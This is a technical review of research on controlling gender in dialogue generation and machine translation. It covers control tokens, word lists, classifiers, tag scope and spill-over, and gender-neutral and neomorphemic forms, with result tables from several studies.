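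Eaton and Naghavi suggest that they may have stopped training at a different point or used a different version of the word list. The word list looks like the more important difference. When their token-only model received the matching tokens, about 34% of its replies had only female words and 15% had only male words. A model that follows its tokens closely should roughly reproduce the proportions in the human replies, but by the original count, 7.61% of those were female-only and 27.21% male-only. The two teams probably counted different words, which makes the claim that the baseline exaggerates the male bias of its training data less secure than the claim that a token can control the output.

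They also tested whether the new conversations were worth paying people to write. Leaving these conversations out of the combined model changed its gendered-word percentages and male shares by no more than about two points and lowered its F1 only from 15.56 to 15.31.

### What the word lists count

The original labelling function combined several existing lists. Some contain words that state a person's gender, such as "king" and "she". *Unsupervised Discovery of Gendered Language through Latent-Variable Modeling* (Hoyle, Wolf-Sonkin and colleagues, 2019) was another source. It analysed 3.5 million digitised books and ranked adjectives by how strongly writers associate them with nouns for women or for men. "Beautiful" and "sweet" were more strongly associated with women, and "brave", "violent" and "just" with men.

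Such adjectives seem to have determined the bin of many replies, even though they are only associated with a gender and don't mark anyone's. Among the examples that Dinan and colleagues print, "You are sweet!" counts as female-only and "You too violent. Lets call a truce" as male-only. A reply that begins "I am just a worker with lots of patience" also counts as male-only, probably because of the word "just", which leaned male in the books in the sense of "fair" but here means "only". "Good" also leaned male, and it was among the combined model's 20 most frequent words with both of the tokens that require a male word and with neither of the others. If the lists included "good", the model could satisfy a request for male wording with a phrase like "have a good day".

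Whether the lists should include words like "good" and "beautiful" depends on what the token is for. A developer who wants a chatbot to stop calling everyone "sir" has no reason to restrict "good". A developer worried about stereotypes may be glad that the female list includes "beautiful", since a chatbot that calls women beautiful and men brave is biased even if it mentions both equally often. But when a list mixes words that refer to gender with words that are only associated with it, a change in the male share could come from either kind.

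Gaps in the lists also affect training. Because "wench" is missing, a reply whose only gendered word is "wench" goes into the bin for no gendered words, and the model learns that "wench" is acceptable with that bin's token. The evaluation can't detect the mistake because it counts words with the same lists.

Even a complete list of gendered words would miss stereotypes expressed without them. For example, the self-description of the LIGHT character called "girl" includes the line "I regularly clean and cook dinner", which would presumably count as free of gendered words if it were a reply. Other definitions of neutrality require more than the absence of gendered words.

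In *Multi-Dimensional Gender Bias Classification*, Dinan, Fan and colleagues (2020) measured how much information about gender remains in a text once the obvious words are gone. They trained classifiers to decide whether a passage from Wikipedia was about a man, a woman or neither. Average accuracy over the three classes was 81.82% with the full text, 78.63% without explicitly gendered words, and 73.28% without gendered words and names. Guessing would give about 33%. Some of the remaining information comes from subject and career, since Wikipedia covers different occupations for men and women. But the result means that a text can still convey a lot about gender after every listed word is removed.

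### Classifiers for the subject, the addressee and the author

Word lists also don't show how a person is involved in the text. The male word refers to the person addressed in "Thank you, sir" but to a person under discussion in "he left". The 2020 paper therefore treats the gender of the person a text is about, the person it is addressed to and the person who wrote it as separate dimensions, called "about", "to" and "as".

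A classifier can also use combinations of words, which lets it separate uses that a list of single words cannot. For example, "bag" usually means an object, but "old bag" is an insult to an older woman.

Dinan and colleagues trained their classifier on eight text datasets combined, taking the gender labels from whatever information each offered. For Wikipedia biographies, they counted pronouns to find the subject's gender. For film subtitles, they inferred the speaker's gender from the character's name or from words such as "daughter". When they didn't know the gender of an author or addressee, they assigned one at random and changed it between passes through the data, so that the classifier would learn to treat both genders as equally likely.

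They then had crowdworkers rewrite lines of conversation to make the gender easy to guess, for example by adding "ma'am" or a woman's name. On these lines, the classifier was right about the subject's gender 62.59% of the time, the addressee's 78.25% and the author's 72.15%. It did much worse on ordinary conversation in three collections of dialogue, where its accuracy for authors and addressees was between about 54% and 60%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two genders. Labels of this quality are a weak basis for control, because a model trained on them learns the wrong association from a large share of the examples.

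Separating the dimensions can still reveal patterns that a single score for masculine language would hide. The researchers applied the classifier to messages that people had marked as offensive or safe. Among messages with a masculine or feminine label, it attributed 65% of the offensive ones to men, compared with 42% of the safe ones. But offensive messages were less often about men (71%, compared with 81% of safe messages).

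To test control, the researchers used the classifier to label 250,000 Reddit comments and put each label in front of its comment as a token, such as "ABOUT:feminine". They trained a separate generator for each dimension, and another with tokens based on word lists, using "feminine" for comments with more female words than male ones and "masculine" for the reverse. Each generator wrote replies to 1,000 lines of small talk for each token. The researchers reported the total number of gendered words and the share that were male, which together give the numbers of female and male words.

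| Token | Gendered words | Male share | Female words | Male words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About a woman | 1,151 | 19.72% | 924 | 227 |
| About a man | 800 | 91.62% | 67 | 733 |
| To a woman | 246 | 48.0% | 128 | 118 |
| To a man | 372 | 75.0% | 93 | 279 |
| By a woman | 227 | 51.0% | 111 | 116 |
| By a man | 402 | 71.6% | 114 | 288 |
| Word list, feminine | 1,158 | 18.22% | 947 | 211 |
| Word list, masculine | 1,459 | 94.8% | 76 | 1,383 |

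The "about" tokens had nearly the same effect as the word-list tokens, which is unsurprising, since writing about someone usually requires "he" or "she". But switching the author token from male to female removed more than half of the male words and added no female ones. Switching the addressee token had a similar effect, with a small increase in female words. Dinan and colleagues trace this pattern to the classifier's training data. In the film subtitles, only a third of the gendered words in women's lines were female, since the women were often talking about men.

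The researchers take the table as evidence that word lists miss important aspects of gender. That is plausible, but counting listed words can't show that the author and addressee tokens control those aspects. Showing that would require readers to judge whether the replies seemed to come from a woman or to address one. The paper offers only examples, such as a reply that began "Awwww, that sounds wonderful" with the female-author token and the reply "You can do it bro!" with the male-author token.

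Both examples are clichés, probably because of where the labels came from. A classifier guessed the Reddit labels from the wording of the comments, whereas the tags on the parliamentary speeches depended only on who was speaking. A comment by a woman who writes "bro" would probably get the masculine label, and the feminine label would go to comments with wording that the classifier associates with women. A generator trained on such labels learns these associations and can exaggerate them.

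A model can also follow a request for female wording and produce a sexist sentence. Asked whether being vegan meant not wanting to be a superhero, the generator with the "ABOUT:feminine" token replied "She's a girl. She can't be a superhero". In response to a line about making friends in a club or at work, it wrote that there was little opportunity because "she's a girl". The word-list generator with its feminine token answered the superhero question by making the woman a vegan and the speaker a superhero. These are single examples that the researchers selected, so they don't show which kind of label produces more stereotypes.

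## Tags for one person among several

A tag at the front of a sentence gives a single gender for the whole sentence, but many sentences mention two people. In "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design", "she" most naturally refers to the developer. A German translation could begin "Die Entwicklerin stritt mit dem Designer", with a female developer and a male designer, or "Die Entwicklerin stritt mit der Designerin", with two women. The English leaves the designer's gender open, so it allows both, but a tag meant for the developer shouldn't make the designer feminine.

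The scope of a tag is the set of words and people in the output that the tag affects. The scope is too wide if the developer's tag also changes words about the designer, and too narrow if some words about the tagged person keep the wrong gender. *ConGA* has an Italian example of such a mismatch, in which a translation addresses the same person as "asciutta" ("dry", feminine) and then as "bravo" ("nice", masculine). Its guidelines number the gender labels by person, so "F1" and "M1" in one sentence mean that the translation gives one person two genders.

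### A test with two people in each sentence

The sentence about the developer comes from WinoMT, a test that Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer introduced in *Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (2019). Each of its 3,888 English sentences mentions two people, usually by occupation, and contains a pronoun that refers to one of them. That person's gender is male in 1,826 sentences, female in 1,822 and neutral in 240. A program matches the English words to those in the translation, finds the noun for the person the pronoun refers to and works out the noun's gender from its form. Accuracy is the percentage of sentences in which this noun has the right gender. Stanovsky and colleagues tested four commercial systems and two research models in eight target languages and found significant gender bias in every language.

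WinoMT checks only one of the two people, so a system that gave everyone in the sentence the pronoun's gender would get a perfect score. In *Neural Machine Translation Doesn't Translate Gender Coreference Right Unless You Make It* (2020), Saunders, Sallis and Byrne also checked the other person. They measured how often the designer, for instance, had the gender that the label gave for the developer, and how much this percentage rose when they trained a model to use gender information. They call this increase ΔL2, and it measures the spill-over. They used the increase rather than the percentage itself because the designer will sometimes match the developer for reasons unrelated to the tag.

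Male and female labels are about equally common in WinoMT, so if a model chose the designer's gender without regard to the developer's, the two would match about half the time. If it always copied the developer's gender, they would match every time, an increase of about 50 points. A spill-over of 25 points is therefore about halfway to complete copying.

### Four ways to place the tags

Saunders and colleagues briefly trained ordinary translation models from English into German and Spanish on a few hundred artificial sentences. The original set had no tags and paired sentences such as "the trainer finished his work" and "the trainer finished her work" with their translations. The researchers left out occupations that appear in WinoMT so that the models couldn't memorise the right forms. They then made four tagged versions of the set, V1 to V4.

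| Scheme | Example | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | the trainer (F) finished her work | A tag follows the occupation |
| V2 | the trainer (F) finished the work | Without "her", the tag is the only clue |
| V3 | the trainer (F) and the choreographer (M) finished the work | A second person has a different tag |
| V4 | the trainer (F), the choreographer (M) | Only the two tagged nouns remain |

For the test, the researchers put the correct tag after the word for the person the pronoun refers to and left the other person untagged. They also limited each model to variants of the baseline's translation that differed only in gender. This kept the BLEU score on ordinary text within 0.3 points of the baseline's.

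| Training set | German accuracy | German spill-over | Spanish accuracy | Spanish spill-over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 60.1% | – | 49.6% | – |
| Original, no tags | 82.3% | 27.4 | 66.3% | 29.7 |
| V1 | 81.7% | 26.6 | 69.0% | 26.4 |
| V2 | 84.1% | 24.2 | 70.9% | 13.2 |
| V3 | 77.4% | 1.1 | 80.6% | 0.3 |
| V4 | 80.6% | 2.0 | 83.1% | 8.7 |

V2 was the most accurate version for German and V3 the least. But V2 made the wrong person match the tag far more often, while V3 had almost no such spill-over. V3 was 6.7 points less accurate than V2 in German but almost ten points more accurate in Spanish. V4 looks like a good compromise for German, but its spill-over in Spanish was considerably larger than V3's. Saunders and colleagues suspect that a bare list with a tag in every example makes the model more likely to apply tags too widely.

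With V1 and with the untagged set, the models gave the requested gender to the other person even more often than to the intended one. Word order may explain this. Each of these training sentences mentions only one person, always at the beginning, whereas in about two thirds of the WinoMT sentences the pronoun refers to the person mentioned second. The models may have learned to apply the gender to whoever came first, and V1's tag may have been too weak a signal to correct this, even though it came directly after the right word.

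### Why two tagged people teach scope

When a training sentence mentions only one person, the model could learn either to give the tagged noun the requested gender or to give that gender to everyone in the sentence. Both rules predict "die Trainerin" for "the trainer (F)", so such sentences provide no evidence for one rule over the other.

The rules make different predictions for "the trainer (F) and the choreographer (M)". The German training translation is "die Trainerin und der Choreograf", and a model that made everyone feminine would give "der Choreograf" a low probability. This raises the training loss, which the model can reduce only by learning which tag belongs to which noun. As with the speech systems whose tags always agreed with the voice, the solution is to add training examples where a simpler rule gives the wrong answer.

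Saunders and colleagues also assigned tags automatically, using the language model RoBERTa to identify whom each pronoun referred to. These tags agreed with the human labels in 84% of sentences. With the automatic tags, V3's accuracy was 79.9% in German and 77.7% in Spanish, with a spill-over of 3.7 and 6.4 points. Some of the additional spill-over probably comes from cases where RoBERTa tagged the wrong person and V3 followed the tag correctly. The researchers also tried a tag for neutral forms. V3 brought no improvement when the test sentences had no tags.

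### Labels for every word

In *Mitigating Gender Bias in Machine Translation with Target Gender Annotations*, Stafanovičs, Bergmanis and Pinnis (2020) labelled ordinary training text instead of writing artificial sentences. One program determined the grammatical gender of each word in the translation. A second program matched these words to the English words and copied the gender labels to them. In a training pair with the Latvian word "sekretāre", for example, the English word "secretary" got the label "feminine". Words without a gender got the label "unknown".

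The labels mark grammatical gender, so they also apply to objects. In Latvian, "injury" becomes "trauma" with a feminine label and "ievainojums" with a masculine one. To use the labels for control, the researchers had to assume that a noun's grammatical gender matches the person's gender. This is usually true, but there are exceptions, such as German "Mädchen" ("girl"), which is neuter. The advantage is that the training data doesn't have to include information about anyone's gender.

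When the system is in use, there is no translation to copy labels from, and most words will have no label. The researchers prepared the model for this by replacing random labels with "unknown" and by adding a second copy of the training data in which every label was "unknown". They then tested it on WinoMT, both with labels from an existing program that works out what pronouns refer to and with the correct labels from the test itself. They tried two such programs, and the table gives the results for the better one.

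| Target language | Accuracy without labels | Automatic labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 66.7% | 81.5% | 89.0% |
| French | 48.6% | 74.4% | 81.5% |
| Lithuanian | 38.0% | 47.2% | 52.8% |
| Russian | 32.3% | 51.4% | 55.9% |
| Latvian | 27.9% | 39.3% | 42.7% |

Automatic labels brought most of the improvement that correct labels did, so finding the right person was not the main obstacle. Even with correct labels, the Latvian system got fewer than half the nouns right. More data raised this to 55.1% in a Latvian system trained on about five times as many sentences. In that system, correct labels raised the share of women for whom it produced a feminine noun from 19.8% to 49.5%.

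General quality hardly declined. With every label set to "unknown", BLEU differed significantly from the baseline only in Russian, where it fell by 0.4 points. BLEU rose by 1.8 to 4.5 points when the labels came from the reference translation, but those labels reveal part of the correct answer, much as the matching tokens did in the fantasy dialogues.

This method should teach scope as well as V3 does, because any sentence with a masculine and a feminine noun has two different labels. The random "unknown" labels also produce many sentences that pair a labelled noun with an unlabelled one, as in the WinoMT test. But Stafanovičs and colleagues measured accuracy only for the person the pronoun refers to, so their figures would be the same if the labels had also changed the wording for the other person.

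### Stating the scope in words

A developer using a large language model can describe the scope in the prompt. Bansal and colleagues did this when they had GPT-4 write masculine and feminine versions of translations for their speech system. They instructed it to make as few changes as possible to match the speaker's gender, without affecting the gender of anyone the speaker mentions. One worked example in the prompt changes "ci sono passato" ("I've been through it", said by a man) to "ci sono passata". That sentence has no gendered word for another person, so it doesn't show how to leave other people's gender unchanged.

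Lee and colleagues, who had good results with the instruction "the speaker is female", also tested sentences that mention several people. They listed each person's gender in the prompt and found that the genders interfered with one another. A language model may therefore mix up people's genders even when the prompt states each one clearly. They also criticised the existing measures of gender accuracy and proposed using a language model to check the gendered forms.

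Tran, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Explicit Gender Information Improve Zero-Shot Machine Translation?*, stated the gender of only one person per sentence, using sentences from WinoBias, one of the collections behind WinoMT. In "The carpenter built the attendant a desk as a gesture of her love", for example, the carpenter is a woman. The researchers first used a large model, Llama 3.3 70B, to identify the person's gender by comparing the probabilities of "male" and "female" after a prompt with three worked examples. This was correct in 99.34% of cases. They then gave the gender to the translating model either by writing "carpenter (female)" in the sentence or by adding the instruction "Use the feminine form for 'carpenter'".

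Like the phrase "She said", the bracketed word isn't strictly a control token. It also added nothing that the model couldn't have inferred from "her". After translation, a program used a dictionary to remove the translated bracket.

The researchers tested five models, three from the Llama family and two from Qwen, in German, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish. They repeated the experiment with deliberately wrong labels, such as "carpenter (male)" for the sentence above. For the main comparison they used a version of COMET, a program trained to estimate the general quality of a translation without a reference translation. All the scores were between 79 and 87. The table shows the average change over the 20 combinations of model and language, compared with a prompt that gave no gender.

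| Information in the prompt | Right gender | Wrong gender |
|---|---|---|
| Tag | +0.45 | −0.66 |
| Instruction | +0.23 | −1.31 |

Tran and colleagues conclude that gender information consistently reduces gender errors and that tags work best. The scores favour tags with the right gender in 15 of the 20 combinations, but the advantage over instructions averages only 0.21 points, and three combinations account for about three quarters of it. Two of these involve the smaller Qwen model, whose scores in Italian and Spanish fell when it received an instruction. The significance tests compare each method only with the plain prompt. Tags were significantly better than the plain prompt in 14 combinations and instructions were in 10, but this doesn't establish that tags are better than instructions.

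The results with wrong labels suggest that the models followed the instructions more closely than the tags. If a method controls gender strongly, switching from the right label to the wrong one should change the score a lot. The average difference was 1.5 points for instructions and 1.1 for tags, and wrong instructions led to lower scores than wrong tags in 19 of the 20 combinations. But an instruction that contradicts "her" in the sentence may also disrupt the translation in other ways, which could explain the larger difference. Only a count of the gendered forms could show which explanation is right.

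### What a quality score can show

Scores fell when the label was wrong, so the models probably used the labels, and COMET was probably sensitive to the result. But a change of half a point in a general score doesn't show how many more nouns were correct. It could come from better gender in a few sentences or from small improvements in wording across many. Spill-over is especially hard to detect this way, since "der Designerin" is as fluent as "dem Designer" and the English sentence permits both.

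The two measures diverged widely in a 2026 experiment with Ukrainian. In *Mitigating Gender Bias in English-Ukrainian Machine Translation Models*, Ivanovs, Welsh and Selenica trained two translation models on 1,287 sentences with a gender tag at the front, then had Ukrainian speakers check the gender in translations of template sentences about 81 occupations. With tags, the COMET score of one model, OPUS-MT, rose from 86.20 to 86.40, about the size of the difference between tags and instructions in the study by Tran and colleagues. But its accuracy on "Anne is an experienced …" fell from 37.0% to 4.9%. Accuracy on the simpler "Anne is a …" rose from 13.6% to 19.8%, but accuracy over both templates fell by half, from about 25% to 12%.

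Even the overall gender accuracy of OPUS-MT rose, from 76.39% to 77.59%, while its accuracy for women fell. This happened because most of the test sentences were about men or people of unstated gender, and the researchers counted masculine forms as correct for the latter. The training set was small, and tags from a larger one might have worked better. Still, the example shows that COMET can rise slightly when accuracy for women drops sharply.

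Good translation scores also don't guarantee that readers can tell the people in a text apart. *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?* (2026) tests this with short English texts in which gendered pronouns help show how many people there are. One of them mentions "the architect" twice, with "her" both times. Four language models translated such texts into Arabic, Russian and Romanian, and human evaluators checked whether the number of people was still clear. Models with high translation quality did not necessarily do well on this test.

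Because they knew of research that had found biases in COMET, Tran and colleagues also had Llama 3.3 70B compare translations made with and without gender information. It chose those made with the information more often in every combination, by 1 to 48 percentage points. However, the researchers told the model in the prompt which gender they wanted and asked it to pay close attention to gender agreement. The result is therefore reasonable evidence that the requested forms appeared more often, but weak evidence that the translations were better in general. It also gives little support for using tags over instructions. Measured by wins minus losses, tags did better in 11 combinations, while instructions did better in 9, including all eight with the two larger Llama models.

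One example from Tran and colleagues shows why the other person's gender needs checking too. A mechanic solves a problem for an editor and then charges a thousand dollars. The pronoun "she" shows that the mechanic is a woman, but the editor's gender is unknown. Without gender information, the larger Qwen model translated this into Italian with a male mechanic, "il meccanico", and a female editor, "la redattrice". The tag corrected the mechanic to "la meccanica" and left the editor feminine. The instruction also corrected the mechanic but changed the editor to "l'editrice", which is closer to "publisher". Tran and colleagues judged the tagged version the most accurate. The editor was already feminine in the baseline, so this example shows no sign of spill-over, but one sentence can't show how often it happens.

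### Measuring scope in newer models

Manna and colleagues applied WinoMT to language models in 2026. Their best model gave 58.6% of the nouns the right gender in Italian, but it scored far lower on paired "he" and "she" sentences, where both versions had to be right. A model that always calls a librarian "la bibliotecaria" fails these pairs because it gets the "he" version wrong. But a model that gave everyone the pronoun's gender would pass every pair, so detecting spill-over still requires checking the second person's gender.

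Such a check depends on reliable gender labels for the output. In *Rethinking Gender Annotation for Bias Evaluation in Machine Translation* (2026), Manna, Rescigno and Vanmassenhove compared human labels for Italian translations with automatic labels from WinoMT and from a language model, Qwen3-8B. Both methods agreed with the human annotators about equally well but made different mistakes. WinoMT's programs sometimes matched the wrong words or couldn't determine a gender. The language model tended to label phrases "masculine" or "feminine" even when they have the same form for both, and worked examples in the prompt didn't reliably correct this. Using a language model to check the forms, as Lee and colleagues proposed, therefore introduces its own errors.

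These errors matter less for the large differences Saunders and colleagues found. The same programs labelled the output before and after training, so some mistakes should cancel out, and labelling errors alone seem unlikely to explain the gap between 24.2 and 1.1 points. The gap between V3's 1.1 and V4's 2.0 in German is too small to mean much.

### One translation with a choice for each person

*Generating Gender Alternatives in Machine Translation* (2024) describes a way to make the scope explicit without relying on the model to respect a tag. The system produces one translation that contains both the masculine and the feminine form wherever the choice depends on a person whose gender the source leaves open. It also links each pair of forms to that person. For "The secretary was angry with the boss", a Spanish version could look like this:

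(El secretario / La secretaria) estaba (enojado / enojada) con (el jefe / la jefa).

The first two pairs belong to the secretary and the last to the boss. Choosing "female" for the secretary selects "la secretaria" and "enojada" together and leaves the boss unchanged. Without the links, a program could combine "la secretaria" with "enojado", which is ungrammatical. There are four possible translations for two people and 2ⁿ for n people, but the system has to generate only one text and its links.

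The accuracy of this control depends on linking each gendered word to the right person. If the system linked "enojado / enojada" to the boss by mistake, the choice made for the boss would determine the adjective's form, though the user could see which words changed. The method also covers only people whose gender is unspecified. In the sentence about the developer and the designer, "she" identifies the developer as a woman, so the system would offer a choice only for the designer and would still have to get "die Entwicklerin" right by itself.

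## Asking for gender-neutral wording

A writer may need gender-neutral wording, which leaves a person's gender unmarked, because the person's gender is unknown or irrelevant or because the person is non-binary. Choosing between "el jefe" and "la jefa" for "the boss" doesn't help in these cases. "Neutral" has at least four meanings, and a model can satisfy a request in one sense while failing it in another.

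### Four meanings of "neutral"

The sentence "The chairwoman announced her decision" is "La presidenta anunció su decisión" in Spanish. It has a different neutral version for each meaning.

| Meaning of "neutral" | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| No gendered words at all | The decision is now public | La decisión ya es pública |
| Words that fit anyone | The chairperson announced their decision | La persona que preside anunció su decisión |
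| Rephrasing that avoids gender | The chair announced the decision | La presidencia anunció su decisión |
| New forms | The chairperson announced xyr decision | Le presidente anunció su decisión |

Spanish "su" means "his", "her" or "their", so only the noun and its article have to change to make the wording gender-neutral. "Persona" is grammatically feminine regardless of the person's gender, and "la presidencia" names the office instead of the person. "Xyr" belongs to a set of new English pronouns that begins with "xe". "Le" is a proposed alternative to the Spanish articles "el" and "la".

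The first English version leaves out the chairwoman, but all four would count as free of gendered words because none contains a word like "she". A token for text without gendered words, like the one in the fantasy dialogues, could therefore produce any of the four.

The last two meanings have nearly opposite purposes. Piergentili, Savoldi and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Gender-Inclusive Machine Translation with Neomorphemes and Large Language Models*, explain that rephrasing conceals a person's gender, whereas some non-binary people choose new forms to state theirs. Rephrasing can also become wordy, so it suits official documents better than conversation. Singular "they" can serve either purpose, since people use it both for someone whose gender they don't know and for someone who has chosen it as a pronoun.

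A model asked for one kind of neutral wording can easily produce another. In *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (You, Nikeghbal and Diesner, 2026), a model prompted to rewrite the sentence about the chairwoman with neutral nouns and pronouns produced "The chair announced the decision to the board members", which has no pronoun for the chair. In translation, the result may not be neutral at all. *FairTranslate* (Jourdan, Chevalier and Favre, 2025) found that language models often translate singular "they" into French as "ils", a masculine plural.

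### A neutral tag with placeholder forms

A neutral tag needs training examples that contain neutral forms, but Spanish and German have no generally accepted set of these. Saunders and colleagues invented placeholders for them in 2020. In their training sentences, "the trainer (N) finished the work" was translated as "DEF entrenadorW_END terminó el trabajo", where DEF stands for the article and W_END for the noun ending. German also had a placeholder for the possessive pronoun. A program could later replace the Spanish placeholders to produce "le entrenadore" or another form the user prefers, so only the replacement rules need updating if conventions change.

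The researchers tested this on 1,826 WinoMT sentences whose pronoun is "they", "them" or "their". As before, the V1 and V2 training sets have one tagged person per sentence, and V3 and V4 have two. Accuracy is the percentage of tagged people for whom the model produced a neutral form.

| Training set | German accuracy | German spill-over | Spanish accuracy | Spanish spill-over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
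| None (baseline) | 2.7% | – | 4.2% | – |
| No tags | 13.5% | 28.8 | 6.4% | 3.9 |
| V1 | 27.3% | 28.2 | 25.4% | 25.1 |
| V2 | 23.0% | 39.6 | 32.1% | 27.5 |
| V3 | 20.2% | 18.7 | 38.8% | 10.0 |
| V4 | 19.4% | 4.4 | 56.5% | 0.7 |

The tag clearly works to some extent, but even the best result, 56.5%, is far below the 83.1% that V4 reached with male and female tags in Spanish. Saunders and colleagues point out that most of the test occupations never appeared with a neutral ending in the training data, so the models had to combine a familiar noun with an ending learned from a few hundred artificial sentences.

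V1 was the most accurate in German, perhaps because its sentences included the placeholder for the possessive pronoun as a second clue. V3 and V4 had no singular pronouns.

Spill-over has to be interpreted differently for neutral tags. The baseline can't produce the placeholders, so the second person should almost never be neutral by chance. The increase of 39.6 points in German therefore means that V2 made roughly 40% of the untagged people neutral, compared with only 23% of the tagged ones. V4 had little spill-over in either language, so training on pairs of tagged people seems to limit the scope of a neutral tag as well.

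Piergentili and colleagues later used placeholders to build a test called Neo-GATE, with 841 English sentences and Italian reference translations. The reference for "the department chair" has one placeholder for the article and another for the ending of "direttor-". Filling them in gives "l\* direttor\*" for people who use an asterisk, or a version with "ə" for people who use that letter. The test can therefore measure whether a model follows the system the user asks for. It also counts new endings used where they don't belong, such as "tavol\*" for a table, which would make a translation hard to read.

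### Prompting and switching off neurons

English has an established neutral pronoun, so a prompt may be enough to get neutral wording. A study by You and colleagues tested this with two open models, Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (7 billion), using two collections of masculine, feminine and neutral sentences. InclusiveGender contains 8,600 sentences of each kind, which GPT-4o wrote from lists of terms such as "fireman" and "firefighter". GCGender is smaller and started from sentences with stereotyped adjectives.

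As a baseline, the researchers prompted the model to rewrite a sentence in a masculine, feminine or neutral form without changing its meaning. They then used the same prompt while switching off some of the model's neurons, the units that respond to patterns in the text. To choose these neurons, they ran sentences of each kind through the model and looked for neurons that activated much more strongly, or more often, for one kind than for the other two. For a neutral rewrite, they switched off the neurons tied to masculine and feminine sentences.

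They counted gendered words such as "he" and "woman" and neutral words such as "they" and "person" in the output. The table gives the results for the neutral target as percentages of all words, with masculine and feminine words added together.

| Model and test sentences | Gendered, prompt only | Gendered, neurons off | Neutral, prompt only | Neutral, neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, InclusiveGender | 1.18% | 1.14% | 14.19% | 14.42% |
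| Qwen 2.5, GCGender | 0.19% | 0.14% | 6.43% | 6.42% |
| Llama 3.1, InclusiveGender | 0.50% | 0.48% | 22.44% | 22.13% |
| Llama 3.1, GCGender | 0.07% | 0.07% | 10.12% | 10.13% |

The prompt alone left very few gendered words, and switching off neurons made almost no difference. By this measure, prompting works well for short English sentences. The task was fairly easy, though, because a third of the test sentences were already neutral.

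People judged the prompt less favourably. Two annotators read 200 outputs from each method and found that 85.4% and 86.9% had only the requested gender with the prompt alone, compared with 99.0% and 94.4% with neurons off. They disagreed about the effect on meaning. One found that the share of outputs preserving the original idea rose from 98.0% to 100%, while the other found that it fell from 93.4% to 85.9%.

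So the prompt alone failed in roughly one case in seven, but this figure combines all three targets, and some of the failures may have come from requests for gendered forms. For example, when asked for a feminine version of a sentence about a police officer, the model wrote "The police said she would take care of her duties", without a feminine noun. The study therefore doesn't show how often prompting fails when the target is neutral.

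The word counts also favour one kind of neutral wording, because they include neutral words from a list but not rephrasing that avoids marking gender. The researchers' list includes "chairperson" and "their" but not "chair". With neurons off, the model produced "The chairperson announced their decision to the board members", which has three words on the list. The prompt-only version, with "The chair" and "the decision", has one, "members". Both leave the chair's gender unmarked, so a slightly lower neutral percentage, as for Llama 3.1 on InclusiveGender, isn't necessarily a worse result.

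Recent commercial models can also avoid guessing someone's gender in longer English texts. *ProText* (2026) gives examples in which GPT and Gemini models retold short personal messages. When someone wrote about ordering a gift for "my husband", Gemini called the writer "the customer" and used "their", without assuming that the writer was a woman. These are selected successes, so they don't show how often the models behave this way.

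### Neutral translation by language models

Translation into a language with grammatical gender is harder because the model may have to restructure the sentence. *Mind the Inclusivity Gap* (Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues, 2025) tested this with mGeNTE, a collection of sentences from European Parliament debates, with 1,500 English sentences for each target language (Italian, Spanish, German and Greek). Half of the sentences give a person's gender and require a gendered translation, while the rest leave it unspecified and require a neutral one.

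Professional translators wrote the neutral reference translations. "Pensioners" is "die Rentner" in the original German translation and "die Menschen in Rente" ("people in retirement") in a neutral one. Three translators worked independently on 200 sentences per language and produced identical neutral wording in only 9% to 15% of cases, so word overlap with a single reference is a poor measure of success.

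Some of their solutions also changed the meaning. One Spanish translator wrote "Hay pensionistas que están a favor", which means that there are pensioners who are in favour, while the original says that pensioners in general are in favour. Another translator, working on a sentence about a European Commissioner, chose a phrase meaning "whoever is at the head of the Commission", which could be read as the Commission's president.

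Savoldi and colleagues tested five open models with 8 to 72 billion parameters. They asked each model to label the English sentence "gendered" or "neutral" and then translate it accordingly. The prompt included four worked examples. In the fullest version, they also recommended neutral synonyms, collective nouns and rephrasing, and told the model to avoid new endings and double forms such as "he or she". They were therefore asking for the second or third meaning of "neutral" and explicitly excluded the fourth.

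The models were good at choosing the label. Their average macro-F1, a classification score that gives both labels equal weight and has a maximum of 1, ranged from 0.88 to 0.94. They also usually translated the gendered sentences correctly. But after labelling a sentence "neutral", they often wrote a gendered translation anyway, more than half the time for many combinations of model and language. The largest model, Qwen 2.5 72B, did best overall. Italian and Greek had the fewest correct neutral translations. General quality scores barely reflected these failures, since the average for Italian was 0.95 out of 1.

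GPT-4o classified each translation as neutral or not. Its labels matched those of human annotators on 92% of 1,000 translations, so its mistakes are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

The label in this experiment resembles a steering token, because the model writes it before the answer. Savoldi and colleagues estimated how much the label and each part of the prompt contributed to Qwen's translations. The label contributed about as much when the translation was wrongly gendered as when it was neutral. The recommendations and the neutral worked examples seemed to matter more. This is unsurprising, since a control token gets its effect from training and these models had seen only four examples in the prompt. The researchers suggest looking for ways to tie the label more closely to the translation.

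### Training and prompting for particular forms

Zahraei and Emami (2025), in *Translate With Care*, provide some evidence that training can help. They collected 3,950 sentences in languages without gendered pronouns, such as Turkish and Finnish, for translation into English. Most mention a man and a woman and then use a pronoun that could refer to either. GPT-4's overall accuracy was 36.0%. It was 89.3% on the 40% of sentences where other clues settled the pronoun, and close to zero on the rest.

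The researchers then trained mBART-50, a much smaller translation model, on examples from the collection. It scored 87.6% on the test sentences, compared with 35.4% for GPT-4, and did well even in two languages it hadn't seen in this training. The correct neutral answer was always "one", as in "My daughter and son are working, and one is happy". The researchers chose "one" because "they" could be plural. "One" works when the sentence has just mentioned two people, but "One is a doctor" would be a strange translation of "O bir doktor". The model learned the neutral wording in its training examples, which isn't necessarily what a user would want.

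New forms are harder to obtain by prompting. In *MISGENDERED*, Hossain, Dev and Singh (2023) told language models which pronouns a person used and had them fill in the missing pronoun in the next sentence. The models chose correctly 34.2% of the time for neutral pronouns such as "they" and 7.7% of the time for new ones such as "xe".

Jourdan and colleagues found similar difficulties in French in 2025. Their test includes 806 English sentences whose French reference translations use new forms such as "iel", which blends "il" ("he") and "elle" ("she"). They tried a plain translation prompt, one that described the model as free of gender bias and LGBTQA+ friendly, one that listed the new forms, and a combination. The table shows how many of the 806 translations contained a new form.

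| Model | Plain prompt | Free of bias | List of forms | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2, 2B | 5 | 9 | 29 | 49 |
| Mistral, 7B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 1 | 4 | 10 | 42 |
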